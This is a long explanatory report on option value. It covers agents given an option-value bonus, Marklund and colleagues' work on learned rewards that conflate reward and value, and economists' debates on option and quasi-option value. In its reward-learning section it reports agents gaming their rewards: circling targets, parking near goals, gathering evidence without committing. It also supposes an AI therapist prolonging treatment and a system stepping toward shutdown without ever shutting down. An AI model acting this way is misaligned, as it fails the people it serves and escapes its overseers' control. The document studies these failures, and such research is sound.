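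In the investment model behind the table, where a wait can be as short as the firm likes, time value is the same as option value in the strict sense. The best fixed plan is to invest at once if the project is worth more than 1 and never to invest otherwise. Suppose that the bonus is λ times this narrower quantity, calculated from the option's real worth and not from the agent's inflated estimate. The agent then invests at a threshold of

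1 + √(1 + 25λ/3)

At λ = 0.04, where the agent in the table never invests, this threshold is only 2.15, and the option keeps a real worth of 0.249. Even λ = 1 gives a finite threshold of about 4.06. As the project becomes more valuable, investing becomes the obvious choice, so the time value shrinks, and the bonus shrinks with it. Meanwhile, the loss from delay grows, and the agent has almost no bonus left to offset it.

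A bonus on strict option value can still stop an agent from acting if the uncertainty lasts, and an agent may be able to make it last. In the running example, suppose the agent has waited and given up A, and can now look at the state for free whenever it likes and then choose between B and C. Looking and choosing is worth 7. The agent collects a bonus of 2λ each period until it looks, so it never looks if 2λ/(1 − γ) is greater than 7. At γ = 0.99, that means any weight above 0.035. With λ = 0.04, never looking scores 8, all of it from the bonus. Good's theorem on free information doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that learning takes away no utility, and this agent loses its bonus when it looks.

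### How much the agent gives up to keep a possibility open

Besides failing to use its option, the agent turns down other payoffs to keep it. In the first example, if someone offers the agent a guaranteed payoff in return for the option, it refuses anything below λV/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, this threshold is 2V, so the agent would refuse 1.9V for an option that could pay at most V and that it will never exercise. A more patient agent gives up more because it puts more weight on future bonuses. At γ = 0.999, with λ still at 0.02, it refuses anything below 20V.

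The agent will also pay a fee each period to keep the option, up to (λ − (1 − γ))V, or 0.01V in the example with γ = 0.99. Fees of that size, discounted and summed over all future periods, come to V. The agent then ends up at −V when it could have had V by exercising on the first day, a loss of 2V. That loss equals the discounted sum of all the bonuses, so it resembles the limit for a single decision, with the bonus now counted in every period.

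Hoarding follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the agent has 100 to spend and can buy options that each cost 10 and would each pay 10 on exercise. An ordinary agent gains nothing from buying them, because each is worth its price. An agent with λ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99 values each option at 20, so it buys ten and exercises none. It would have paid nearly 20 for each. If the 100 could have bought something the agent values in its own right, the agent has given that up.

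In the investment model, an ordinary firm invests when the project's value, X, reaches 2, for a net gain of 1. An agent with λ = 0.03 waits until X reaches 3.73. X may fall back before then, and if it does reach 3.73, the gain comes later. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.78 when X is 2, so the agent gives up 22% of a gain it could have had for certain. At λ = 0.035 it gives up 43%. At λ = 0.04 it gives up the whole gain, and it would refuse to invest even if the project were worth 100 and still cost 1.

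### Endless delay without double counting

An agent that waits a long time may have counted everything correctly. Pindyck describes how oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but uncertainty about future prices had grown. Greater uncertainty can explain this apparent hoarding without an added term, because it makes an option worth more and also makes it right to wait longer before using it. In the model, raising the volatility from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the threshold from 2 to 2.76, a bigger change than a weight of 0.02 produces. A long wait is therefore weak evidence of an added term unless we also know what the agent believes about the risks.

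An agent can also delay forever without the added term. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck explains that if the share pays no dividend, the holder should never exercise the call before it expires, because the share's whole return comes from movements in its price, and the call already captures those, so the holder loses nothing by waiting. When the call expires, the holder exercises it if the share is worth more than the fixed price. If the call has no expiry date, the holder never exercises it. Similarly, in the investment model, the firm never invests if the payout rate is zero, however valuable the project becomes.

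The economist Paul Samuelson ran into this result while working on warrants, which are long-lived rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. In *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, Samuelson (1965) objects that existing theory implied that nobody would convert a warrant before it lapsed, and that a warrant with no expiry date would be worth as much as the share itself. He calls the second implication paradoxical. The theory also didn't fit the facts, since Tri-Continental's perpetual warrants sold for less than the equivalent shares, and their holders were steadily converting some of them. He thought part of the problem was the theory's assumption that warrants earned no higher return than shares, even when the shares paid dividends.

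In the last row of the table, too, the option seems worth as much as the project and the agent never uses it, but waiting affects the real payoff differently. With a payout rate of zero and the other numbers as before, the option is worth 0.50 if the agent invests at a threshold of 2, 0.90 at 10, and 0.99 at 100. Each higher threshold increases the option's real value, even though never investing earns nothing. With a payout rate of 4%, the same three thresholds give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0099. The agent with the bonus loses real value every time it raises its threshold, and the bonuses make up the difference in its score.

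In a 1983 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock asks when one should drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which gets better forever. Whatever day the owner picks, a later day would be better, but if he always waits, he never drinks the wine. This problem arises even if his utility function has no term for options, because there is no best day to drink it.

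Discounting can give the owner a reason to open the bottle. Suppose that after n years the wine gives n/(n + 1) units of pleasure, which is ½ after one year and ⅔ after two, and keeps rising towards 1. An owner who doesn't discount the future always gains by waiting another year. An owner with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 should drink it after nine years (ten would be equally good), because after that the wine improves too little to justify the delay. Now suppose he also gets a bonus each year equal to 2% of the pleasure the wine would give if he drank it that year. The bonus always outweighs the 1% lost to discounting, so he never drinks it.

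The owner who doesn't discount and the owner with the bonus both end up with a full bottle. Under the first owner's utility function, never drinking is the worst thing he can do, and he would do better by picking almost any date and sticking to it. The second owner's utility function gives never drinking the highest possible score, so thinking harder about the problem won't help him.

Agents that don't discount are also the most sensitive to an added term. With γ = 1 and a payoff that never changes, an agent without a bonus is indifferent between acting today and tomorrow, and it may put off the decision forever, since no single postponement lowers its payoff. Because 1 − γ is zero, any positive weight on the bonus makes the agent strictly prefer waiting. Setting λ to zero and solving again shows whether the bonus or the lack of discounting causes the delay. The investing agent in the table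 goes back to a threshold of 2, and the wine drinker with the bonus opens his bottle after nine years, but the owner who never discounted still has no day on which to drink.

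## Learned reward functions that treat means as ends

In the examples so far, someone adds a bonus to the utility function on purpose, and setting the bonus's weight to zero removes the problem. A similar bonus can be added by accident. Engineers often can't write down exactly what they want a program to achieve, so they show people examples of its behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. People tend to prefer behaviour that ends in a promising position, even if it hasn't produced results yet. Marklund and colleagues argue that the fitted function therefore rewards an agent for being close to a goal. They prove that in one simple environment a small reward of this kind stops the agent from ever reaching the goal.

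### Mixing reward and value

The agent in their model doesn't have the person's true reward function, so it maximises an estimate of it, which they call a proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if, in every situation,

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy is the value function. The definition also covers any proxy that can be put in this form by multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant. When β < 1, dividing the right-hand side by 1 − β gives reward + λ × value, with λ = β/(1 − β). Conflation therefore adds a term like those in the earlier sections, except that this term rewards the whole continuation value, not just option value.

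The model has no discount factor. It ranks policies by their long-run average reward per step. The value of a situation is how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and acts well than if it earned the best possible average at every step.

### The three-state example

The agent moves between a common state, an instrumental state and a terminal state, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. It has two actions, "move" and "stay". Choosing "move" in the common state takes it to the instrumental state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Choosing "move" in the instrumental state always takes it to the terminal state, where it collects M and then returns to the common state. The agent can stay indefinitely in the common or instrumental state, but not in the terminal state.

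Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. Being in the instrumental state instead of the common state avoids an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.186, so the value of the instrumental state is 18.63 higher.

| State | Reward | Value (common state set to 0) | Proxy at β = 0.05 | Proxy at β = 0.1 |
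|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

At β = 0.1, the proxy reward is still about twenty times as high in the terminal state as in the instrumental state. But going round the cycle earns only 20.94 in proxy reward every 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 0.96 per step. The agent therefore goes to the instrumental state and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can produce. An agent that did nothing would earn 0, and one that chose between "move" and "stay" by tossing a coin would earn about 0.09.

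At β = 0.05, by contrast, the agent behaves perfectly. Its behavior changes abruptly at β = 0.061, as it does at the threshold of 1 − γ for an agent that holds an option forever. The next table gives the degree of conflation above which the agent stays in the instrumental state permanently. The figures were calculated for this report from the exact condition that Marklund and colleagues derive.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state (ε) | M = 20 | M = 1,000 |
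|---|---|---|
| 1 | no degree is enough | no degree is enough |
| 0.5 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 5.1% | 0.2% |

When ε is small and M is large, the threshold is close to 1/M + ε. The conflation has to cancel the penalty of 1 in the instrumental state, which takes a β of about 1/M, and then outweigh the reward the agent could get by going round the cycle. If M is 20, a longer wait alone can't bring the threshold much below 5%. If there is no wait, even complete conflation does no harm, because the agent can reach the terminal state every three steps.

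Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, in this example, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3, so at β = 0.1 it needs an M above 900. These limits are stricter than necessary, since an M of 20 is enough at β = 0.1 if ε is 0.01.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

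Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, but her AI assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

The usual method of learning rewards from comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, excludes the second explanation. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks one. The method assumes that her choice depends only on the rewards within each clip, and that she picks the clip with the higher total more reliably as the difference grows. Marklund and colleagues assume that she also counts the value of the state in which each clip ends.

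The three-state example shows how large the resulting error can be. If both clips start in the instrumental state, and the agent stays there in one and moves to the terminal state in the other, the true rewards of the two final states differ by 21. Their values differ by only 1.19, because an agent one step from the terminal state is almost as well off as one that has reached it. In the model, the person therefore picks the clip that reaches the terminal state only about 77% of the time, and the method gives that state a reward only 1.19 higher than the instrumental state's. If both clips start in the common state, the person almost always picks the one that reaches the instrumental state, so the method gives that state a high reward although its true reward is −1.

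Theorem 2 covers comparisons of this kind, between single steps from the same starting state. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant, so the conflation is complete. Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, assuming that the person's values are correct. The agent ends up earning −1 per step whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01 this threshold is about 1.01, and the goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1.

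The assumption of unlimited data matters little here. Once the method has learned the difference of 1.19, the agent will stay in the instrumental state if the learned reward there exceeds the common state's by more than 0.012. A modest number of comparisons would be enough to detect a preference much stronger than that. The length of the clips matters more, because with longer clips the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm in that case too, but Theorems 2 and 3 don't cover it.

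The result also depends on what people are judging. Work by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, considers people who judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. A reward function that records exactly this shortfall leaves the best policy unchanged. In the three-state example, it would penalize the agent by 1.19 each time it stayed in the instrumental state. (Some forms of reward shaping, which rewards an agent for progress, similarly take back the reward they give.) However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the shortfall.

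### Where the harm is likely

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make slight conflation dangerous:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Options tend to have both features. The agent usually gets an option's reward only once, and it can hold the option for a long time without being rewarded for holding it.

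Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from a trained agent comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which is consistent with conflation of means and ends, though nobody measured how much conflation there was. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. This case is less clear, because the agent sometimes jumped and missed. The learned reward function may also have rewarded near misses, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a separate fault.

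The same behaviour appears when designers write the rewards by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished the lap. An agent that earned reward for steering a simulated bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

Two further examples are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who learn to resist an urge for a minute and later for much longer. If the learned reward function gives reward for short periods of resistance, the therapist can keep collecting it by having patients repeat them, whereas a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. In the second, a person wants an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have a high value, so a conflated reward function gives reward for them, and the system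 has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

Researchers who train language models to solve problems in stages often use a process reward model, a program that scores unfinished work. According to *FunPRM* (2026), the score reflects how likely the work so far is to lead to a correct answer. Researchers commonly estimate this by having the language model finish the same partial solution several times and counting how often the answer is right. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the share of correct answers estimates the continuation value under the model's current policy. Giving that value as a reward at every step would therefore be close to complete conflation. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the sum of its step scores produced more thinking steps and fewer incorrect solution steps, and became what the paper calls an "armchair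 general".

An experiment on video editing comes closer to the agent that never uses its option. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent received one reward for its results and another, with a fixed weight, for the quality of its process. Late in training it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result, so its process reward rose while its results reward fell. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero partway through training prevented this, and the agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on results alone. The process reward was a judge's opinion of each turn, and there is no evidence that it tracked continuation value. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of rewarding means in general than about conflation as Marklund and colleagues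 define it.

### How far the result applies to option value

The three-state example contains no option value in the strict sense, because the agent knows how the environment works and learns nothing that would change its plan. The fixed plan "always move" is optimal, and all the value that the proxy wrongly rewards comes from that plan. If the added term had rewarded only option value, it would have added nothing and the agent would have behaved correctly.

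An option-value term can still fail in the same way if the agent can prolong its uncertainty, as in the earlier example where the agent never took its free look at the state. That example supports the comparison better than Theorem 1 does, because the theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for future work.

Their definition of conflation is also strict. The proxy has to mix reward and value in the same proportion in every state, and the value has to be correct for an agent that acts optimally. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit this definition. In the three-state example this hardly matters, because the agent's behaviour depends only on how the three proxy rewards compare. With M = 20, ε = 0.01 and the other two rewards correct, any reward above 0.2 for the instrumental state keeps the agent there, whatever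 caused the error. In a larger environment, an uneven mixture might do more or less harm, and the theorems don't show which.

### Learning goals and expectations separately

If people judge a clip partly by where it ends, the learning method can take this into account. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring each clip by

rewards within the clip + the value the person places on its final state

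The method fits both parts to her choices, and the agent then maximises only the reward. Her expectations don't have to be correct. Suppose she wants a robot to reach some treasure, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right. She will prefer clips in which it heads left. The method can attribute this preference to the value she places on the left edge as a route to the treasure, so the learned reward need not favour being there.

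Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function can express what the person wants in the long run. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Then, if a reward function and a value function together fit all her preferences between clips, the reward function matches her long-run preferences.

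The method was tested on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations influenced the choices more strongly. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the values of the final states cancelled out.

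An error of 0.1 may still be too large, since a typical error of about 0.03 on the same scale can keep the agent in the instrumental state in the three-state example. The simulated people also chose exactly as the method assumed, which real people may not do. The method has some protection against this. If people judge only the rewards in each clip, it can set all the values to zero and still learn the right reward function, whereas the usual method can fail if people look ahead.

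Another approach is to correct a flawed reward function after seeing what it leads to. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward function. They collect people's preferences between the behaviour it produces and that of a reference policy, and use them mainly to lower rewards that are too high. People compare whole runs instead of short clips, so they have less of the future to anticipate. In their tests on standard problems, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. In the three-state example, correcting a single reward would be enough.

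In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider flawed objectives more generally. They give conditions under which a highly capable agent that pursues almost any fixed objective does worse than one acting at random. The conflated agent in the three-state example also does worse than random. They suggest keeping the agent's policy close to a safe starting point, stopping its training early, or having it keep learning what people want while it acts. The first two also limit the good it can do. Continued learning would let a designer lower the reward for the instrumental state once the agent had settled there. However, the therapist example suggests that one correction may not be enough, because the agent might find another intermediate goal to repeat.

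## Economists' dispute: a separate benefit, or a correction for something left out

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether appraisals of public projects should include a separate entry for option value. The question comes up when a government decides whether to build a dam that would flood a valley, or whether to keep a loss-making railway open. Reiling and Anderson (1980) point out in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a review of the early debate, that such an entry would give opponents of many development projects an argument based on economic efficiency.

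Economists have used "option value" for two different quantities. One is the premium that cautious people would pay to guarantee that something will be available if they want it. The other, quasi-option value, is the correction needed when an appraisal leaves out the chance to learn before an irreversible decision. A simplified appraisal may need to add one or both, but neither is extra utility.

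### The park that cannot cover its costs

Consumer's surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she pays. If a visit to a park is worth $50 to her and entry costs $10, her surplus is $40. If she isn't sure she will want to go, her expected surplus is $40 multiplied by the probability that she will.

In 1964 Burton Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay, so the revenue includes all of the visitors' surplus. If the revenue still doesn't cover the costs, the usual advice is to close the park. Weisbrod objected that people who might want to visit one day would also pay something now to keep that possibility. The owner can't collect this money, because while the park is open these people can visit later whether or not they contribute now. Closing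 it could therefore be a mistake, and a public subsidy could be justified, even if many of these people never visit.

Weisbrod also applied the idea to hospitals, which are a stronger example. Patients' fees may not cover the costs of a town's only hospital, but healthy residents benefit from it too. They might well pay more to keep it open than their future treatment there would be worth on average, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Weisbrod thought every good had some value of this kind, but that it mattered most for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, that they can't store, and that are very costly to start producing again once production has stopped.

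Millard Long replied in 1967 that the possible visitors' payments were just consumer's surplus under another name, so an appraiser should use option value "in place of and not in addition to" it. Adding the two would count the same value twice. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of wanting to visit the park next year, and a visit would be worth $50 to any who did. The owner can expect ten visitors and $500 at the gate. If these people care only about averages, not risk, each would pay $5 now for free entry next year, which also comes to $500.

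This is the same $500, collected earlier and from more people. The gate money already accounts for the 90 people who will stay at home, since they had the same chance of coming as the people who visit. If the park costs $800 to run, an appraiser who adds the two sums gets $1,000 and keeps the park open, although its possible visitors value it at only $500 in total.

The owner couldn't collect both sums in any case. Someone who must pay the full $50 at the gate gains nothing from being allowed in, so she wouldn't pay in advance for the right to enter. Richard Zeckhauser made this point in 1969, and Byerlee repeated it in 1971.

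### What people would pay to be sure

Long's reply holds for people who don't mind risk. In 1969 Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the payment to an insurance premium, which buys relief from uncertainty. Economists had to compare two sums of money to settle the dispute.

The option price is the most that a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to be sure of having access. To find it, suppose that situation i has probability πᵢ and leaves her with income Yᵢ. Her utility in that situation is Uᵢ, which depends on whether the park is open and how much money she has. The option price OP makes her expected utility the same with and without the park:

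Σ πᵢ Uᵢ(open, Yᵢ − OP) = Σ πᵢ Uᵢ(closed, Yᵢ)

Her surplus Sᵢ in a single situation is the payment that would leave her equally well off there:

Uᵢ(open, Yᵢ − Sᵢ) = Uᵢ(closed, Yᵢ)

In 1971, Cicchetti and Freeman defined option value as the option price minus the expected surplus, OP − Σ πᵢSᵢ, and later writers adopted this definition. Earlier sections used the term for the gain from flexibility, which is a different quantity, so calling this one the premium is clearer.

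Byerlee had already framed the problem in terms of expected utility. If a person is certain to want the visit, her option price equals her surplus and the premium is zero. If she isn't certain, she may pay for a visit she turns out not to want. Byerlee concluded that a cautious person could therefore pay less than her expected surplus.

Reiling and Anderson object that Byerlee left out the loss to someone who doesn't buy the option and later wants to visit. But the surplus already measures how much worse off that person is without a visit when they want one. Subtracting the loss again would count it twice, so the objection seems to repeat the mistake Long warned about.

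Cicchetti and Freeman argued that the premium is always positive for people who dislike risk. If they were right, appraisers who rely on expected surplus would always undervalue parks and hospitals. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that the premium can be positive or negative, even for people who dislike risk.

### Why the premium can be negative

Suppose Ann and Beth each have $100 and a 50% chance of wanting to visit a park. Each gets a surplus of $36 if she wants to go, so her expected surplus is $18. Each woman's utility is the square root of her money, adjusted for the park. Both dislike risk, because an extra dollar adds less to their utility the more money they have.

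If Ann wants to visit and can't, she feels as though she had lost $36. Beth doesn't mind missing a visit, but getting one feels to her like a gift of $36.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with the park closed, if she wants to go | 8 | 10 |
| Utility with the park closed, if she doesn't | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility with the park closed | 9 | 10 |
| Option price | $19.00 | $17.19 |
| Expected surplus | $18.00 | $18.00 |
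| Premium | $1.00 | −$0.81 |

After paying $19, Ann has $81 and a utility of 9 whether or not she wants to visit. The option removes her risk, as insurance would, and she pays an extra dollar for that. After paying $17.19, Beth has a utility of 10.9 if she goes and 9.1 if she doesn't. Without the option, her utility would have been 10 in either case, so the option adds risk and she will buy it only at a discount.

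Schmalensee and his opponents used the same definitions, so it wasn't obvious why they disagreed. Robert Anderson (not Reiling's co-author) found the reason in the longer version of Cicchetti and Freeman's argument, which they published with two colleagues in 1972. In *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, Anderson (1980) traces their conclusion that option value is positive to two assumptions. One is that a person with a given income is equally well off whether or not she wants the good, as long as she can have it. The other, which the 1972 version doesn't state, is that her income is the same in every situation.

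Ann satisfies both assumptions and Beth violates the first. To see the effect of the second, suppose that Ann's income will be either $200 or $100, and that she will want to visit only if it is $200. Her expected surplus is still $18, but now she would pay only about $15.16 for the option, because she would benefit from it only when she was rich and would have wasted her money when she was poor. Anderson accepts that Cicchetti and Freeman's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he gives it little practical weight because the option in their analysis guarantees its buyer the same utility whatever happens, and very few real options do that.

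### A gap between two sums of money

Ann's expected utility is 10 when the park is open and free, and 9 when it is closed. The difference of 1 already reflects both the chance that she will want to visit and her dislike of risk, so an appraiser who calculates expected utility has no premium to add. The premium appears only when he converts that difference into dollars, because the option price and the expected surplus are two different ways of doing so.

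The $1 premium corrects Ann's expected surplus of $18 to her option price of $19. If the appraiser starts from the option price, adding the premium counts her dislike of risk twice. If he adds the option price to her expected surplus, he gets $37, nearly twice what she would pay. Weisbrod's argument holds only in a narrower form than he claimed. Expected surplus can understate what a hospital is worth to people who fear being without one, and it can overstate the value of a treat.

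Economists disagreed about what appraisers should measure. Schmalensee recommended expected surplus as the best available approximation, though he knew it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. In 1975 Peter Bohm agreed that the error could go in either direction but rejected the recommendation. He argued that appraisers can't calculate expected surplus because they don't know how likely each person is to want the good, but that they can at least try to find the option price, for example through interviews or by selling rights of access.

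Economists also disagree about whether governments should count people's dislike of risk. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that the cost of bearing a risk almost disappears when a very large number of people share it, so the premium for a project whose risks are spread that thinly should be close to zero. Schmalensee answered that the benefits of a public project often go mainly to a small part of society, so the risks aren't widely shared.

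Reiling and Anderson add that a development project can create options too. If people would pay a premium to be sure of keeping a valley, they might also pay one to be sure of the electricity from a dam. An appraiser who adds a premium only for the valley biases the comparison. By 1980 economists had theories of how to measure the premium but no measurements, and Reiling and Anderson were inclined to leave it out of appraisals.

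### Learning before an irreversible decision

In 1974 Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a different reason for caution about development. Clearing a forest is practically irreversible, and the planner may later know more about what it was worth. If she leaves it standing, she can decide again with that knowledge. This argument holds even for people who don't mind risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a model of a tract of wild land. A planner decides how much of it to develop now and how much later. She can't reverse development, and she knows its first-period benefits but not its second-period benefits. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so she does best to develop either the whole tract or none of it.

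Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the uncertain benefit in the second. If the planner preserves the land now and won't learn anything before she decides again, the value of preserving is

B₁(preserve) + max{ E[B₂(preserve)], E[B₂(develop)] }

where E stands for the expected value. If she will learn how B₂ turns out before she decides, it is

B₁(preserve) + E[ max{ B₂(preserve), B₂(develop) } ]

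Quasi-option value is the second total minus the first. By Good's theorem on free information, it can't be negative.

Now suppose that developing the whole tract yields 2 in the first period and, with equal probability, either 10 or −6 in the second. Undeveloped land yields nothing. The planner learns which of the two it will be before the second period, whatever she does in the first.

- If she develops now, she can expect 2 + 5 − 3 = 4.
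- If she preserves the land now and ignores the chance to learn, she plans to develop it later for an average of 5 − 3 = 2.
- If she preserves the land now and then develops it only in the good case, she can expect half of 10, which is 5.

A planner who ignores learning compares 4 for developing the land with 2 for preserving it, so she develops. With learning included, preserving is worth 5, so she should preserve the land. The quasi-option value is 5 − 2 = 3, her gain from a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 6. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax that the mistaken planner would have to charge on development to reach the right decision. Subtracting 3 from the value of development leaves 1, which is less than the 2 she calculated for preserving the land.

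Quasi-option value can come entirely from being able to develop after good news, rather than from avoiding harm. If the bad result were −14 instead of −6, a planner who expected to learn nothing would never develop, and preserving the land would be worth 0 to her. With learning, preserving it would still be worth 5.

Now go back to a bad result of −6, but suppose that developing yields 4 in the first period.

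| Yield now from developing | Develop now | Preserve, ignoring learning | Preserve, counting learning once | Preserve, counting it twice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Preserve |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Develop |

In the second row, developing the land is worth 6 and preserving it is worth 5, so developing is the right choice. A planner who has already allowed for learning and then adds the quasi-option value puts preservation at 8, preserves the land and loses 1. A planner who ignores learning makes the right choice here, but only because the yield from developing is so high.

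Ignoring learning and counting it twice can each lose the planner up to 3, the full quasi-option value. Preserving the land is right as long as the present yield is below 3. A planner who ignores learning develops at any yield above zero, so she goes wrong between 0 and 3. If she counts learning twice, she preserves the land at any yield below 6 and goes wrong between 3 and 6. Adding the term as a precaution is therefore no safer than leaving it out, unless the planner knows that her calculation has omitted learning.

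### Where the critics agreed

Myrick Freeman criticised some of Arrow and Fisher's conclusions in 1984. He described quasi-option value as "a product of an appropriately structured decision analysis" rather than an input to it. Fisher and Hanemann agree, saying that it isn't a separate benefit if the appraiser has properly allowed for what the planner might learn. In the example, the 5 for preserving the land already includes 2 from a fixed plan and 3 from learning, so adding the 3 again would count it twice.

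They also explain that cost-benefit analysts still need the concept because these analysts tend to replace each uncertain quantity with its average. This gives the wrong answer when the planner can wait for the uncertainty to clear up, and quasi-option value is the size of the resulting error in valuing preservation.

Freeman also claimed that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann reply that he confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land. When the present yield is 4, that net benefit is 5 − 6 = −1, but the quasi-option value is 3. Arrow and Fisher never denied that developing at once could be right.

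Quasi-option value can also exceed the value of the information. If the present yield is 2, a planner who can't learn develops the land and gets 4, while one who can learn preserves it and gets 5, so learning is worth 1. If the present yield is 4, the planner develops either way, so learning is worth nothing. The quasi-option value is 3 in both cases because it measures what learning is worth on condition that the planner preserves the land, as *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) explains. She shouldn't pay 3 for a research programme just because the quasi-option value is 3.

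The same paper includes a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to produce perennial corn, which farmers wouldn't have to replant each year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed only a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any future benefit. On their figures, the expected future benefit was $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. A planner who used only these averages would develop the habitat if doing so had any advantage in the present.

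Fisher and Hanemann calculated an option value of $0.328 billion for preserving the habitat. The planner should therefore develop only if the present benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than this amount. A planner who counted the option value twice would require an advantage of $0.656 billion, and could reject a development worth up to $0.328 billion more than preservation when the option value is counted once. The figures depend on guesses about what breeders would discover, so they matter less than the method.

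Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking planners how much they would pay for information about future benefits, assuming they preserve the land for now. The answer would be an estimate of the correction for learning. An appraiser could add it to a calculation based on averages, but not to one that already allowed for the planner's later choice.

### When only development brings the news

In the example, the planner learns the result even if she leaves the land alone. Freeman pointed out that a planner can sometimes learn it only by developing the land, and Miller and Lad made the same point independently in 1984. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development.

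They doubt that it is typical of conservation decisions. In their view, the main uncertainty is usually about environmental damage or the value of the preserved land, and researchers can study both without developing the land. Biologists can test plants for medicinal uses while the forest is still standing, and a deliberate search turned up the wild corn.

The amount of development needed to reveal the result also matters. Suppose the present yield of the whole tract is 2, developing a tenth of it would reveal the result, and leaving it alone would reveal nothing. A trial on a tenth of the land yields 0.2 now. In the good case, the planner then develops the rest and gets 10. In the bad case, she stops and loses 0.6 on the part she has developed. On average the trial is worth 0.2 + 5 − 0.3 = 4.9, compared with 4 for developing everything at once and 2 for preserving everything now.

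If she had to develop the whole tract to learn the result, she would learn it too late to use it, and she would be choosing between 4 and 2. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the policy conclusions depend heavily on assumptions of this kind.

In this case, a planner who routinely credits untouched land with a quasi-option value of 3 would value preservation at 5 and wrongly reject the trial, which is worth 4.9. Preservation is worth only 2, because she learns nothing from untouched land. The added term credits preservation with a benefit it doesn't bring, rather than counting a real benefit twice.

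### Matching the correction to the calculation

Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the time value described earlier, also differs from quasi-option value. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate found an error in his argument in 2005. Traeger explains the difference by comparing a planner who can wait and learn, one who can wait but won't learn, and one who must choose between acting now and never acting.

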